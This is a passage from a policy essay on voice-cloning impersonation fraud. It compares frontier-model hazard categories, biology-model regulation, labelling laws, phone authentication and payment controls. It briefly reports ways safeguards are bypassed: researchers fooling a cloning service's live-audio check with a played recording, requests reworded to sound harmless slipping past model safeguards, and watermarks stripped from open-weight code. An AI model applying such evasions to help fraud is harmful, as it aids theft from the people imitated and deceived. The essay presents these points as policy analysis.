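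Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules that would apply to a developer based on criteria such as its annual spending on AI research or computing. One reason it gives is that small models can be surprisingly capable. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding in 2024 but was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

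Rules of this type could in principle cover a small voice generator made by OpenAI or Google, but Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose that. They set narrow systems aside and aim their rules at the new dangers of the most advanced AI. They point out that identity fraud is already illegal, though they allow that harmful uses of AI may require new laws. A start-up that sold only cloned voices would presumably spend too little to be covered.

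Companies can also cover more than the law requires, but this voluntary protection is uneven. OpenAI discussed impersonation when it assessed its video generator Sora under its frontier framework, and Google is holding back speech editing in Gemini Omni. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated their spring test of six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. Election images are a different problem from cloned voices, but the result suggests that voluntary restraint by several companies can leave plenty of alternatives.

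The sceptic is therefore right about small and open-weight voice cloners, which are the easiest tools for fraudsters to get. The sceptic's claim is much weaker for large video generators and the speech features of general-purpose models.

### Whether a category affects only covered models

Developers also use a hazard category to decide what to test, and the test can include other companies' tools. The closest precedent is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). An AI agent is a general-purpose model connected to software that lets it carry out a task over many steps. The biological tools are specialised models and programs that help scientists with tasks such as designing proteins and planning experiments.

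The Forum is concerned that an agent and a tool may be more dangerous together than either is alone. Many biological tools are hard to use, but an agent can choose the right one, prepare its inputs, interpret its results and pass them to the next tool, so a person without the usual training can benefit from it. The Forum therefore wants developers to evaluate agents and tools together. It also wants them to monitor what an agent does with its tools, because the warning signs may be spread over many steps and not appear in any single exchange with the user.

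Developers could test for impersonation fraud in the same way. They could connect a frontier model to a voice cloner and a phone line, then measure how well it posed as a particular person in calls to volunteers. Figueiredo and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but their callers did not copy anyone's voice. Developers could also watch for agents that repeatedly send scripts to a voice-cloning service and then place calls. None of this would require a framework to cover the cloner, which would be part of the test equipment.

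Existing methods allow for such tests. In its earlier report on frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum says that threat scenarios should specify the "complementary tools" an attacker would use alongside a frontier model. It also describes arrangements for developers to share what they learn with one another and with outside experts. If a developer found that its model could conduct convincing calls in a cloned voice, it could warn banks and phone companies, which might be able to act on the warning regardless of which voice-cloning tool a thief used.

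This approach can work only if the fraud involves a frontier model. When a person speaks through a voice converter, frontier model developers have nothing to monitor. The Forum acknowledges a similar limit in biology, where developers are not in a position to monitor the wider range of biological tools and no organisation can manage the combined risks alone.

Companies may also fail to run these tests unless fraud is on their lists of hazards. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they assessed scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because frameworks tend to cover only predefined categories. This is a reason to add a fraud category even if it doesn't restrict any voice-cloning tool. The sceptic's last claim is true of restrictions, but it doesn't account for what developers could learn and share.

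### The similar debate about biology models

Biosecurity researchers have been arguing about specialised models for several years. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes the risks of language models from those of biological design tools. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* suggests that the specialised tools may be more dangerous than chatbots and will probably need their own policy.

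The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists biological attacks among the risks that companies must assess. But *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) points out that the European Commission's rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose models depends on whether a model can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that generates proteins seems to fall outside it. The paper's main example is ESM3-large, which designs proteins and took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the EU threshold.

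Hopkins proposes two solutions. The Commission could accept protein sequences as a form of language, or recognise that a model may be general within biology. The second solution is at least plausible for ESM3, which can work with a protein's sequence, shape and function. But that solution would not help with a voice cloner, which performs only one task even if it can copy many voices.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, also conclude that the AI Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3. They suggest four remedies:

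- The Commission could read the existing definition more broadly and designate ESM3 as a general-purpose model with systemic risk.
- It could revise its guidelines to remove or loosen the language requirement.
- Lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model can count as a systemic risk without being general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls.

They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. For voice cloning, the amendment looks like the best fit, because the requirement to be general-purpose is the first one that excludes voice cloners. Even then, the Commission would have to find that a cloner's capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models, which would be hard to show for one small program among many similar ones.

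Some researchers doubt that biology models need such rules. Qureshi and colleagues cite Peppin and others (2025), who consider current biological tools unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, complained that people who want to prevent biological attacks by regulating AI often fail to explain what AI would contribute. This objection is weaker for cloned voices, because investigators have already linked deepfakes to large thefts.

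US President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As Ball noted, the threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A similar reduction for speech models would achieve very little, because a voice cloner trained on eight chips for a week would still be far below the lower threshold.

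Lower thresholds may miss the most accessible biology models too. Qureshi and colleagues give a training figure of 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest version of ESM3, which is free to download. That is hard to reconcile with its 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion training tokens they report:

6 × 1.4 × 10⁹ × 771 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

To reach the higher figure, the small model would have had to go through its training data about 165 times. The figure probably belongs to the largest version, the 98-billion-parameter model that Hopkins discusses. If so, the version that anyone can run is at about one-fifteenth of the EU threshold, and changing the language requirement alone would not bring it within the rule of thumb.

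Other proposals rely less on compute. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, describes an option for the government to identify the riskiest biological tools, require their developers to assess them, and allow only researchers with relevant expertise to have unrestricted access. It also considers helping society cope with wide access. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that everyone who supplies biological AI should have responsibilities in proportion to what the tools can do. One reason it gives is that methods for making general-purpose models behave safely transfer poorly to biological models.

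Restricting access would be harder for voice cloning than for biology models. Relatively few people need an advanced protein-design model, and many of them work for institutions that can vouch for them. Many more people have ordinary uses for voice cloning, including audiobook producers, film dubbers and people who are losing their speech. Some developers of biology models also leave dangerous data out of training, but developers of voice-cloning models have no equivalent data to leave out, because a model that can copy a willing narrator's voice can also copy a chief executive's.

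The possible harm also differs in scale. A biological attack could kill thousands of people at once, which gives lawmakers a reason to regulate a specialised model before anyone has misused it. Hopkins and Qureshi and colleagues confine their proposals to biology, and their arguments don't commit them to frontier rules for voice cloners.

### Four meanings of "capture"

Whether a hazard category captures impersonation fraud depends on whether "captures" means that it names the risk, measures it, imposes duties or reduces losses.

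A hazard category can name this risk, and Meta's framework already mentions impersonation as part of large-scale fraud. But naming a harm does not settle who has to act on it. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) complain that people use the label "AI legislation" for state laws on subjects as different as deepfakes and rogue AI systems. Their primer's subtitle separates where to intervene from why. A hazard category for impersonation fraud would give a reason to intervene, but the intervention would still target the frontier developer.

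A hazard category for general-purpose models can measure part of the risk. A developer can test what its own model adds to a fraud, including when the model can use a voice cloner. The tests so far are not good enough. Mai and colleagues tested only text, although they note that much of the reported fraud involving AI uses synthetic images and video, and they want future tests to cover other media. Even a good test of a frontier model would not measure how many thefts people commit with a voice cloner alone.

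A hazard category can impose duties on frontier developers, but not on companies that make only voice cloners. Those duties could have some legal force. Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promised to test for fraud might therefore risk a fine if it failed to do so, unless a court decided that the law covers only promises about catastrophic harm. This uncertainty could discourage companies from adding the category.

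The effect on losses would probably be small, mainly because fraudsters can switch to other tools.

### How switching limits the effect

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose fraudsters would commit 100 thefts with cloned voices, and in 60 of them they would also use a frontier language model to write messages or plan the conversation. A new hazard category leads developers to add safeguards that block 80% of this use. Three quarters of the blocked fraudsters switch to another tool and carry on, and the rest give up. The number of frauds prevented is:

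60 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 12

The safeguards never touch the 40 frauds that involve no frontier model. Of the 60 that do, 12 get past the safeguards and 36 go ahead with a different tool. The result depends heavily on how many blocked fraudsters switch:

| Share of blocked fraudsters who switch | Frauds prevented out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 48 |
| 25% | 36 |
| 50% | 24 |
| 75% | 12 |
| 90% | 4.8 |
| 100% | 0 |

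At a switching rate of 75%, perfect safeguards would increase the number of frauds prevented only from 12 to 15. Reducing the switching rate to 50% would increase it to 24 without better safeguards. If only one company adopted the category, it would therefore prevent very few frauds, because fraudsters could move to a rival's chatbot. If every frontier developer adopted it, fraudsters would have to use an open-weight model or do the writing themselves. Both are quite easy for a short fraud, so the true switching rate could be well above 75%.

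Safeguards may also block less than the assumed 80% of use. In the tests by Mai and colleagues, rewording requests to sound harmless raised the average score for usable material by 0.86 points on a six-point scale. The scores remained low, but a safeguard strict enough to block every such request would annoy many honest users.

The example could also understate the benefit, because it assumes that every fraud succeeds after the fraudster switches tools. If the replacement tool were worse and one in six of those 36 frauds failed, the safeguards would prevent 18 thefts instead of 12.

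The share of thefts prevented can also overstate the share of money saved. Suppose professional gangs commit ten of the 100 frauds and steal $1 million each time, while less organised fraudsters commit the other 90 and steal $10,000 each time, for a total of $10.9 million. Professionals are more likely to have another tool ready, so all 12 prevented frauds might be small ones. The safeguards would then stop 12% of the thefts but save only $120,000, or about 1.1% of the money.

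Safeguards on the voice cloners themselves would apply to all 100 frauds. With the same blocking and switching rates, they would prevent 20. But a fraudster can download a cloner and run it where no company can block anything. If 90% of blocked fraudsters did so, the safeguards would prevent only eight frauds, fewer than the 12 in the original example.

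## Rules that apply to the generator, the recording, the call or the payment

No company can block a voice cloner that a thief has already downloaded, but the thief still has to reach a victim, usually by phone or through a meeting app, and get someone to send money through a bank. Governments and companies have made rules for each of these steps, and none depends on how much computation was used to train a model. The table shows how the main rules would apply to a recorded video meeting like Arup's and to a phone call in a voice cloned with an open-weight model.

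| Rule | Who has to comply | Status in December 2026 | Recorded meeting like Arup's | Call using an open-weight clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and identity checks | Voice-cloning services | Voluntary in most countries, compulsory in mainland China | Only if the thieves used such a service | No |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | People who misuse a voice, and suppliers of tools made mainly for that | In force | Lets the imitated person sue | The same, but probably not against the developer |
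| NO FAKES Act | People who make or spread unauthorised copies, and online platforms | Not law | Would let the imitated person sue | The same |
| EU marking duty | Suppliers of AI systems | In force | Could leave a watermark in the video | Not if the developer released only the model |
| China's labelling rules | Generator services, platforms and users | In force in mainland China | Could leave a label in the file | Unlikely if the thief works offline |
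| US limits on AI voices in calls | Callers | In force | No | Yes, if investigators can find the caller |
| US caller authentication | Phone companies | In force | No | Only if the caller forges a number |
| Call-backs and second approvals | Whoever is paying | Mostly voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| UK reimbursement | Banks and payment firms | In force | Not for a large company | Yes, for consumers and very small businesses |

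### Checks at voice-cloning services

A company that sells cloned voices can ask for proof that the speaker agreed, refuse to clone certain people's voices, and find out who its customers are. Most governments leave these checks to the company. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies it examined failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

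ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo let the researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio once they had ticked a box saying they had the right to do so. NBC Miami reported that the other two services were stricter. Resemble AI required audio recorded in real time, but the researchers got around this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required the speaker to read a specific consent statement, which is hard to fake without a clone from another service. A fraudster could have made that clone with any of the first four services.

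Descript was less careful about checking customers' identities. Claburn reported in The Register that Descript, Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT asked new customers only for a name and an email address. A fraudster can invent both, so the police have little information for tracing the account's owner.

The test is more than a year and a half old, and some of these companies may have improved their checks since. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) repeated the findings in October 2026 and did not mention any improvements.

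Some companies also block particular voices. In early 2024, ElevenLabs began refusing to clone the voices of candidates in major American and British elections. This approach suits a short list of famous people, but it would be much harder to apply to finance directors, because there are so many of them and a service can't easily tell whose voice a customer has uploaded.

Account records can still be useful after the event. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a fake of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. Bloomberg reported that a detection company traced the voice to ElevenLabs' software and that ElevenLabs suspended the account used to create it.

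Since January 2023, China has required services that generate or alter voices and faces to verify users' real identities. The services must also tell anyone editing another person's face or voice to get that person's consent. These rules apply in mainland China but not in Hong Kong, where the Arup theft took place.

### Who can sue over a copied voice

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security) took effect in July 2024. It lets people sue anyone who uses their voice without permission. Unusually, it also covers anyone who supplies a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation.

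The words "primary purpose" protect most developers of voice cloners. A company can point to legitimate uses such as dubbing, and so can the developer of an open-weight cloner. Someone who sold a program for imitating particular singers would face a greater risk of liability.

Congress has considered a national version, the NO FAKES Act. It would give everyone a property right in their own voice and appearance, according to *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026). People who made or distributed an unauthorised copy could be liable, as could online platforms that knowingly hosted one. The version introduced in April 2025 also covered products designed primarily to make unauthorised copies of specific people.

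One of the bill's sponsors presented it as a way to stop scammers (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). It would be most useful against fraudulent adverts, because a celebrity who found a fake investment video could demand that the platform remove it before more people saw it. It would be less useful against fraudulent phone calls and video meetings, which are over before anyone can send such a demand.

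Both laws also give the right to sue to the person whose voice was copied, so the victim who sent the money would have to rely on other laws. Neither person could collect damages if no one can find the thief.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If the bill passes, Tennessee's law will survive, because the bill preserves state digital-copy laws that existed on January 2, 2025.

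Consumer Reports argues that selling a voice cloner with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection rules, so authorities could act without a new law. Enforcement would put pressure on commercial services, but would do little about copies of a free model that people have already downloaded.

### Marks in the recording

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a generator to mark its output in a machine-readable form and make the output detectable as AI-generated. It also requires the deployer, meaning whoever uses the generator professionally, to tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake.

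These duties cover voice cloners of any size. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list face replacement and realistic speech in a particular person's voice among the changes that a provider must mark. They also classify a realistic video of a synthetic chief executive congratulating staff as a deepfake, so a company that made such a video would have to label it even if it did not intend to deceive anyone.

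The labelling duty would also apply to a professional fraudster, because the guidelines treat any activity that regularly earns someone money as professional and make no exception for crime. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* reports that the EU's code of practice on labelling calls for a spoken disclaimer in audio, with reminders in longer recordings. A fraudster imitating a finance director on a call will not include the disclaimer, because it would ruin the fraud and the penalty for omitting it is minor compared with the penalty for theft.

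The provider's duty is more promising because it doesn't rely on the fraudster's cooperation. A generator can add a watermark, a slight change to the sound or picture that people don't notice but the right software can detect. It can also store a signed statement of origin in the file's metadata, the information saved alongside the recording. Each method has weaknesses, and the Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standards, according to Paul, Weiss. Slaughter and May explain that the code commits signatories to using both digitally signed metadata and marks that people can't perceive.

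In a meeting like Arup's, the signed statement would have stayed on the thief's computer, because a meeting app transmits the picture and sound of a video played into a call but not the original file's metadata. A watermark could have reached the other participants if it survived compression, but someone would have had to look for it. The Act requires providers to make detection tools available, but it doesn't require an employee or a meeting app to use them.

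If the victim had recorded the meeting, a watermark could also help the police learn which company's generator made the fake and ask that company for its records. They could not read the customer's name from the watermark, because the Commission doesn't want marks to process information about the content's creator. The company might not have useful records either, since the final code made internal logging optional, according to Freshfields.

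Criminals can also attack the watermarks. In 2025, Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarking schemes against 22 kinds of distortion and removal attack, and none withstood all of them. So although finding a watermark is good evidence that a recording is fake, failing to find one is very weak evidence that it is real. Employees who treated a call as safe because it had no detectable watermark would be worse off than if they had never checked.

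The Commission allows providers to leave brief, real-time content unmarked if marking it isn't technically feasible, nobody stores it and the people exposed to it know that it is artificial. This exception would not cover a live face swapper used secretly in a video call, so its provider would have to find a way to mark the picture in real time.

The largest gap is in the treatment of open-weight models. A free, open-source program that someone can use directly to generate speech is an AI system, so its provider must mark the output. Under the guidelines, this duty does not cover a model released as a component for others to build on. A developer that publishes only the weights can therefore leave marking to whoever turns them into a product, and a thief who does this at home will not mark the output.

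Some open-weight developers add watermarks anyway. Resemble AI included one in Chatterbox, a voice cloner it released in 2025. But users have the code, so someone with modest programming skills can remove the step that adds the mark.

Both EU duties began on August 2, 2026. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), providers of older systems had until December 2 to start marking their output, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Reed Smith (2026) reports that by February 2, 2027, providers must also have a way for different companies' watermark detectors to work together. Until then, a victim may have to guess which company's detector to try.

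The code of practice is voluntary, and companies that don't sign must still obey the law. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on November 18, 103 of which had signed the section for providers. Of Consumer Reports' six companies, only Resemble AI was on the list, though Meta, which bought the company behind PlayHT in 2025, had also signed. ElevenLabs had not signed, but Massin (2026) writes in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that the company has been working with Google to make AI content easier to recognise.

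China's labelling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, put more responsibility on the websites and apps that distribute content. Generator services must add visible or audible labels to realistic faces and voices and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find one or suspect that one is missing. For audio, the warning can be spoken or can be beeps that spell "AI" in Morse code.

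A service may supply a file without the visible or audible label if the customer asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep records for at least six months, which could help investigators more than the label would. But the system mostly depends on checks made when someone publishes a fake on a platform, and a thief who plays it to one employee in a private meeting avoids them.

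### Checks on phone calls and meetings

On February 8, 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers generally need the recipient's consent to use such a voice, and recipients can sue for $500 or more per call. The ruling still stands, but since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, trial judges no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the law.

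A fraudster who calls a grandmother in a cloned voice breaks this rule, whatever software made the voice. It is less clear whether someone speaking live through a voice converter also breaks it, because a person is talking but software produces the sound. This matters little for fraud, which was already illegal. A video meeting like Arup's isn't the kind of phone call the 1991 law covers.

The New Hampshire calls show that other phone rules can be more useful. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for forging the caller ID, and it did not need to prove anything about the voice to do so.

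American phone companies have a system for catching forged numbers. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature that includes a rating of how sure the company is that the caller is entitled to use the number. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can warn the recipient or block the call. The FCC has required large companies to use the system on their internet-based networks since 2021.

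The signature is only as reliable as the first company's checks. Lingo Telecom gave the fake Biden calls the highest grade even though the number belonged to somebody else, and later paid $1 million to settle the FCC's case. Authentication also confirms only the number, not who is speaking, so it would not have helped Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian mother whose story Arshad tells. She answered a call from an unknown number and heard what sounded like her daughter crying for help.

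For automated callers, the EU instead requires providers, under another part of Article 50, to design conversational AI systems to tell people that they are talking to a machine. According to the Commission's guidelines, an AI agent must also disclose who it is acting for. These requirements would apply to a commercial version of ViKing, the automated caller that Figueiredo and colleagues built, but a criminal who assembled a similar caller from open-weight parts would leave out the disclosures.

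Detection software is designed to recognise fakes without anyone's cooperation. Pindrop and Reality Defender sell tools that analyse meetings on services such as Zoom and warn participants about suspected deepfakes. Independent error rates from real business calls are hard to find, so the best evidence comes from fakes that had already circulated online.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) collected deepfakes from social media and from users of a detection website. On a standard measure of accuracy, open-source detectors scored 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than in older tests. Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than trained forensic analysts, whose accuracy the researchers estimated at about 90%.

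Commercial audio detectors also vary widely in accuracy. In 2024, the American broadcaster NPR tested three of them on 84 short clips, about half of which were clones of its reporters' voices. The best detector got three clips wrong, while the worst got about half wrong. The clips were clean, and the poorer sound quality of phone calls could make detection harder.

False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than missed fakes. Sun and colleagues describe one comparison in which people recognised genuine speech more reliably than several detectors did. A company whose staff take 50,000 calls a year, one of them fake, will get about 1,000 false alarms from a detector that wrongly flags 2% of genuine calls. Staff will soon learn to ignore them. If a payment rule limits the detector to the 200 calls that request an unusual payment, it will produce about four false alarms, which makes it much more useful.

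Another approach is to check what the caller says rather than whether the voice is real. Google's Pixel phones can warn users when a caller's requests resemble a known scam, such as an urgent demand to move money. This could work equally well against a human mimic and a voice cloned with an open-weight model, although a scammer posing as a boss may make requests that sound much like ordinary work.

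### Checks before the money moves

The simplest payment control is a call-back. Before sending the money, the employee phones the person who supposedly asked for it, using a number the company already has. A cloned voice doesn't help the thief because the real person answers. A call-back before the first transfer would probably have prevented the Arup theft.

A second approver adds protection only if that person checks the request independently. Fideuram's chairman told his finance department to arrange the transfers, but staff carrying out a chairman's order may assume that he has already checked it. The most senior people therefore need to follow the same call-back rule as everyone else, because they are the people thieves most want to imitate and, in this case, to deceive.

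A personal question can expose an impostor when a call-back isn't possible. In July 2024, someone imitating the voice of Ferrari's chief executive phoned one of the company's managers about a confidential deal. The manager asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up, according to Bloomberg. The method is weaker if the impostor has been reading the executive's messages.

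Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies voices and persuasion, told Arshad that relatives should agree on a code word in advance. The Del Mastro case shows why people need to practise using it. The caller played only a few seconds of the supposed daughter's voice, then ordered the mother not to speak and kept her following instructions for five hours. She wired $5,400 to Mexico before she phoned her daughter, who had been at work all day. A caller who won't let the victim ask for the code word or ring the relative directly should be treated as an impostor.

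Most call-back rules are a company's own policy, though insurers sometimes make them a condition of cover. Since June 2026, American payment rules have required all businesses that send payments through the ACH network, which handles much of the country's payroll and bills, to have procedures for spotting payments that someone authorised under false pretences. Each business chooses its own procedures, and the requirement doesn't cover wire transfers, which thieves often use for large sums.

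Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before sending a transfer. The check protects businesses as well as consumers, and can expose a thief who poses as a known supplier but gives an account in another name. It would not have stopped the transfers from Fideuram to China and Hong Kong, because the rule covers only euro payments within the EU.

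Britain has gone furthest in making payment firms bear the cost of fraud. Since October 7, 2024, they have had to reimburse eligible victims who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's firm and the recipient's firm each pay half. The rule applies whether the thief used a cloned voice, a human mimic or a typed message. Firms can refuse to reimburse victims who were grossly negligent, unless those victims were vulnerable.

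The Payment Systems Regulator reported that firms returned 88% of the money lost in eligible cases during the scheme's first nine months, or about £112 million. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, recorded fewer cases of this kind of fraud in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses rose by 12%. These totals include cases outside the scheme, and it is hard to know what they would have been without it.

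The division of costs may have a more lasting effect than the refunds. The firm that holds a thief's account now loses money when a victim pays into it, so the firm has reason to close suspicious accounts and question new customers. That could hinder thieves whether or not they use AI.

Few business victims qualify for reimbursement. The British duty covers consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees, and it excludes international payments, so a company the size of Arup would not be covered. American law is less generous. Banks must generally refund transfers that consumers did not authorise, but not transfers that consumers were tricked into making. A company whose employee ordered the payment usually bears the loss.

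### Scattered rules and downloaded models

A critic could reasonably object that these rules are a patchwork, and that a single set of duties for AI developers would be easier to understand and enforce. A European watermark, an American phone signature and a British refund involve different authorities and protect different people. A thief can stay outside all three rules by using an unmarked model, a private meeting app and a foreign bank account.

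This patchwork of rules leaves gaps, and some of the rules described here would barely have affected the largest known thefts. But a single set of duties for developers would leave a worse gap, because developers can't control copies of an open-weight model. Payment controls don't depend on controlling the model, so a company that phones the real finance director will discover the fraud whether the voice came from ElevenLabs, a program on a laptop or a human impersonator.

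Payment controls also apply to frauds that involve no AI. In a Gallup survey that Arshad cites, victims reported that AI or a deepfake was involved in only 12% of scams in 2025. Victims may not always notice when AI is used, and the survey covered many kinds of scam besides impersonation. Even if the true share were several times higher, a rule about generators would not cover a large share of scams.

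These controls also have a switching problem, because thieves can look for another victim instead of another tool. As an invented example, suppose thieves attempt 100 frauds against companies that would otherwise pay. Half of the companies require call-backs, and their staff follow the rule 80% of the time, so the call-backs stop 40 frauds. If the thieves then rob a company without the rule in half of those cases, the net reduction is only 20. The benefit to one company can therefore be larger than the benefit to everyone, and it matters how many companies adopt the rule.

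Sharing information can make switching harder. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) describes a programme through which more than 50 financial institutions exchange information about fraud with the company. Meta says the information has directly led it to remove tens of thousands of accounts, profiles and pages. A bank that learns of one theft can help cut off the account the thieves were using to approach other people, even if nobody identifies the model they used.
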